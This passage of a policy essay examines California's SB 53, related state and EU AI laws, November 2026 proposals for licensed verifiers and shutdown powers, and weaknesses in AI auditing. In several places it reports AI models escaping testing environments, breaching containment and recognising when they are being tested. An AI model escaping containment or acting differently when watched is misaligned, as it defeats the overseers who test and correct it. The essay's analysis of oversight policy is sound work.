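Under SB 53 the developer decides what "serious" means. It might have asked the model virology questions, or had its own biologists rate the model's answers. It might have tested only the public version, which refuses dangerous requests. That would show how well the refusals work, but not what someone could get from the model by bypassing them. The developer only has to publish a summary, and the Attorney General can't win a case over a good-faith statement that was reasonable at the time.

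Suppose a state agency sets the test. Researchers recruit 100 volunteers with no training in biology and give them a planning task that is harmless but resembles a dangerous one. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Biologists grade the work without knowing which volunteers had access to the model. The agency counts the model's help as serious if it raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points.

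If 5 of the 50 volunteers without the model succeed and 14 of the 50 with it do, the success rate is 18 percentage points higher with the model, and the developer can no longer make its claim. Legislators can compare that figure with another developer's. It also measures marginal risk, because the volunteers without the model had a search engine.

But the developer can choose which run to report. With groups of 50, chance typically moves the measured difference by about eight points in either direction, so a model that truly adds 18 points would still pass about one time in seven. A developer that quietly ran the trial four times, with new volunteers each time, would have a nearly even chance of at least one pass it could publish.

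An auditor could prevent this. With access to the company's records, the auditor would know how many trials it had run. With access to the model, the auditor could turn off its refusals and check that the volunteers had used the most capable version. But without an outside standard, the auditor could only confirm that the model met the company's own definition of "serious", however lax that was. A standard would supply a better definition, but without an audit, outsiders still couldn't check how many trials the company had run or which version it had tested.

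A standard can also specify in advance what happens after a bad result, for example by requiring two named safeguards before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and "externally enforceable" and to tell the authorities when a model crosses one.

### Laws that go beyond SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The newer laws differ mainly in whether they require an outside party to check the company's work.

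| Law or code | Status | Must an outsider check the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, though a state office will oversee developers |
| SB 315, Illinois | Audits begin in 2028 | Yes, once a year |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Signed in September 2026 | No; they regulate the auditors |
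| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, EU | Published in 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Yes for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's proposals of November 2026 | Not law | Yes, continuously |

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish a report each year. SB 53 creates no equivalent office.

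Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audit that California's legislature removed from SB 53 in September 2025. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as who can reach the model weights, or whether the company ran every test it had promised. It is much less useful during an emergency. An auditor who spends two weeks a year at a company has about a 4% chance of being present during any given three-day event, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor could study the logs afterwards if the company had kept them.

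Officials see more under the European Union's code than under any American law in force. Companies that sign it send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They also promise to let qualified outside evaluators test models in the code's riskiest class, unless a model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company can't find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable search. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. Signatories still define their own risk tiers, so the code provides stronger checks than standards.

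California's two auditor laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, address the prior question of who is fit to do an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a two-tier system.

AB 1405 creates the compulsory tier. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California who sells audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months, or take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Each report must include the audit's scope, results and supporting documents, along with remedies for the problems found, and auditors must keep their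 reports for at least ten years.

SB 813 creates the voluntary tier, a state credential for "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but according to Mondaq, one of them lets a company use an audit to help limit its legal liability if its system causes harm. For a developer that faces lawsuits, this could be a stronger incentive than SB 53's $1 million penalty. But a company that buys an audit as a legal defence wants a favourable result, so the quality of the defence depends on how independent the auditor is.

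### What California proposed in November

On 18 September, nine days after he signed the auditor laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year and convened four experts to recommend stronger safety laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

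The experts were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute; Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to design laws and regulation for AI. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and published its conclusions as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

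The agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which large developers would have to meet throughout a model's training, development and release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise.

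These proposals resemble SB 1047 more than they resemble SB 53, and in several respects they go beyond both.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force | Proposals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | None required | Continuous, by licensed verifiers |
| Source of the safety rules | A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
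| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to do it | Not covered | Developers must show that they can, and the state can order it |
| Using AI to develop AI | Not covered | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Developers disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can cap it |

The 72-hour figure comes from the Future of Privacy Forum. The rule on unredacted findings has a precedent in SB 1047, which would have let the Attorney General see auditors' full reports, according to the California Legislature.

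Officials could use the shutdown power only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control of a model. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had gone wrong and update its guidance.

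The cap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could limit how much computing power a company uses to have its models do AI research. This part of the plan is the furthest from disclosure, since it would restrict what companies do even if they reported everything honestly.

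Other recommendations would close gaps in SB 53. They would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. They would also count a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on research, whatever its revenue, so a well-funded company with few customers could no longer avoid most of the duties.

### The evidence behind the proposals

The case for SB 53 ends with a prediction that companies' disclosures will help the state write better rules. The November proposals are the first new rules that can be used to test that prediction.

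Newsom based his case on incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments", along with companies' efforts to have AI build new AI models. Nick Maduros, head of the Government Operations Agency, said that "recent events" had shown the need for more oversight. CalMatters likewise described the expert panel as a response to cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. None of the officials quoted said that an SB 53 framework, transparency report or confidential summary had revealed a problem.

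The public learned of the best-known incidents from a victim and from the developers' own statements. SB 53 required none of these disclosures, so the public argument for the new rules would look much the same if the act had never passed.

Confidential filings may still have played a part. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings and could have drawn on them without citing them. If so, SB 53 worked as its supporters hoped, but nobody outside the government can confirm it. The act's formal channels couldn't have helped by November, because the first public summary of incidents and the first review of the act's definitions weren't due until 2027.

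The content of the recommendations is better evidence of SB 53's influence. The shorter deadline, the wider whistleblower protection and the new test for large developers all amend the act's terms, which suggests that officials used its first year to learn where it was weak. The proposed disclosure of computing power used to automate AI development resembles what Charnock and colleagues asked for in their work on internal use. So the state has probably learned more from SB 53 about how to write a disclosure law than about how dangerous the models are.

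Ziosi gives the act more credit, calling it a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policies. That may prove right once the state has several years of incident reports to compare, but Newsom did not wait for them. He had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, and by September 2026 a few months of public incidents had apparently persuaded him that he now had one.

The developers' accounts of those incidents were useful evidence. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack and METR's independent investigation gave officials much more than a press report could. The working group had wanted this kind of openness, and it informed policy. The record doesn't show that officials needed a legal disclosure requirement to get it, though a company whose attack had no outside victim might have disclosed much less.

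### Reception and prospects

The proposals are not binding, and most need new legislation. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom's term ends in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, said, "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," and promised to work quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

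His statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), which collects only praise. In it, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the combination of state-defined minimum standards and independent verification, and wanted Newsom to call a special session immediately. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, highlighted the proposed power to require corrective action, which SB 53 does not give the state.

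Anthropic responded cautiously. Its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the conversation about independent evaluation move forward. Cuéllar had co-led the working group behind SB 53. His move to Anthropic shows how few people work on these questions and how easily they move between advising the state and working for the companies it regulates, though it doesn't discredit the group's findings.

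Wiblin hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and would go further than the agency. He thinks the plan has good prospects, because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses of the state legislature and he expects Congress to have trouble passing weaker rules that override California's. He considers a court challenge the bigger danger. Rules on testing and safeguards govern conduct more than speech, so the compelled-speech objection should be weaker against them than against SB 53's risk assessments. Companies could still argue that California was trying to regulate business done elsewhere.

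CalMatters noted that the agency dealt only with catastrophic risk and left out discrimination, job loss and harm to children. The report's coauthors argue that a system of licensed auditors would later make it easier to test for those harms too.

### Can auditors measure anything useful?

Auditors can't do better than the tests available to them, and those tests are poor. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is hard to learn much from a test about what happens outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems grow more complex. "It's a mess," she said of tests involving several agents.

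This weakens the case for a legal threshold based on a score much more than it weakens the case for inspection. An auditor can find out whether a test environment can reach the internet, how many people can copy the model weights, or whether a company left a test out of its report, all without a science of AI behaviour. Several of the 2026 incidents began with a failure of containment, which is closer to ordinary computer security than to measuring a model's abilities.

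A harder problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In the earlier example, an honest test exposed 80% of developers with bad safeguards, and a clean report was worth 4.6 to the state. Suppose models recognise half of all tests, and a recognised test exposes only 20% of the bad cases. The overall rate falls to 50%, and the value of a clean report falls to 1. An independent auditor who reruns the same test doesn't solve this problem, because the model can recognise the test again.

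Auditors could partly get around this by using the logs of a company's internal agents to study what models do in ordinary use. An annual visit would rarely be enough for that, so evaluators would have to work inside the company for long periods. This is why Newsom's order raised the idea of embedding them and why Woodside praised the proposal to require it.

Testing can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face and the breaches by Anthropic's models showed. A law that requires more tests on models with their safeguards switched off creates more chances for a model to escape from a test. The state could require verifiers to meet the same containment rules as developers, but compliance would be expensive for small nonprofits.

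### Who pays the auditor?

Evaluators now sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators that this makes them less candid. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she described one attitude as "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers.

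Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

The invented numbers show how much a little deference costs. Let an auditor's test expose 80% of the bad cases, and let the auditor soften a share *s* of the bad findings to keep the client. The state then hears about 0.8(1 − *s*) of the bad cases, and the report is worth

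7 − 12[1 − 0.8(1 − *s*)] = 4.6 − 9.6*s*.

If auditors soften a quarter of their bad findings, the report's value falls by more than half, to 2.2. If they soften about half, the value falls to zero, and the state should ignore clean audits.

AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest don't remove this pressure, because an auditor with no shares or friends in the company still wants next year's contract. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Either change would help if it stopped developers from dropping auditors over unwelcome findings. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff. The letter also asked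 that companies admit several evaluation groups, so that each could notice what another had missed.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, admired the report but noted that it explicitly leaves the legislature to decide who pays for verifiers and who selects them. He found this encouraging. These are also the decisions on which companies have the most to gain from lobbying, since a strict standard constrains them little if they can choose a lenient verifier.

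### Too few people, and tests that go out of date

Most researchers who could evaluate frontier models already work for the companies that build them, Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She adds that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT and his colleagues argue that a proper audit needs experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and should examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models.

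The shortage of auditors matters less for catastrophic risk than for AI regulation in general, because so few companies build frontier models. If ten developers each needed a permanent team of eight evaluators, the state would need 80 people. The difficulty is paying them enough to stay and keeping them independent when their most likely next employer is a company they have audited. AB 1405 restricts auditors who recently worked for the company they audit, but restricting where auditors can work next would discourage people from taking the job.

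The timetable is a more serious worry, because California's registration rule doesn't start until 2029. Wiblin fears that AI systems could begin doing essentially all the work of building their successors as early as summer 2027, and he wants limits in place within nine months. If he is right, a carefully built profession of auditors will arrive too late, and the state would have to start with whoever is available. But rushing could leave California with weak, officially licensed auditors if his date is several years too early.

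People also disagree about whether making audits compulsory improves them. Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely to reassure the public. O'Shaughnessy thinks that a company audited because the law demands it will tend to do the minimum, and that auditors will find it harder to win internal support for deeper changes. Both views are plausible, because a mandate should raise the effort of a developer that would otherwise allow no audit but may lower the effort of one that already invited outsiders in voluntarily. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality, which would at least expose the least thorough audits.

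Amodei's objection to SB 1047, that tests written into law soon go out of date, applies to any standard, and New York City's flawed formula for hiring audits illustrates the risk. The November plan is meant to avoid this by having the state set the aim and verifiers design the tests. For example, the state could require that a model not give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and a verifier could replace the 100-volunteer trial once a better test existed, without a new law.

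That flexibility could let two verifiers interpret the same aim differently, and developers would prefer the more lenient one. The state would then need staff who could tell a better test from an easier one before renewing a licence.
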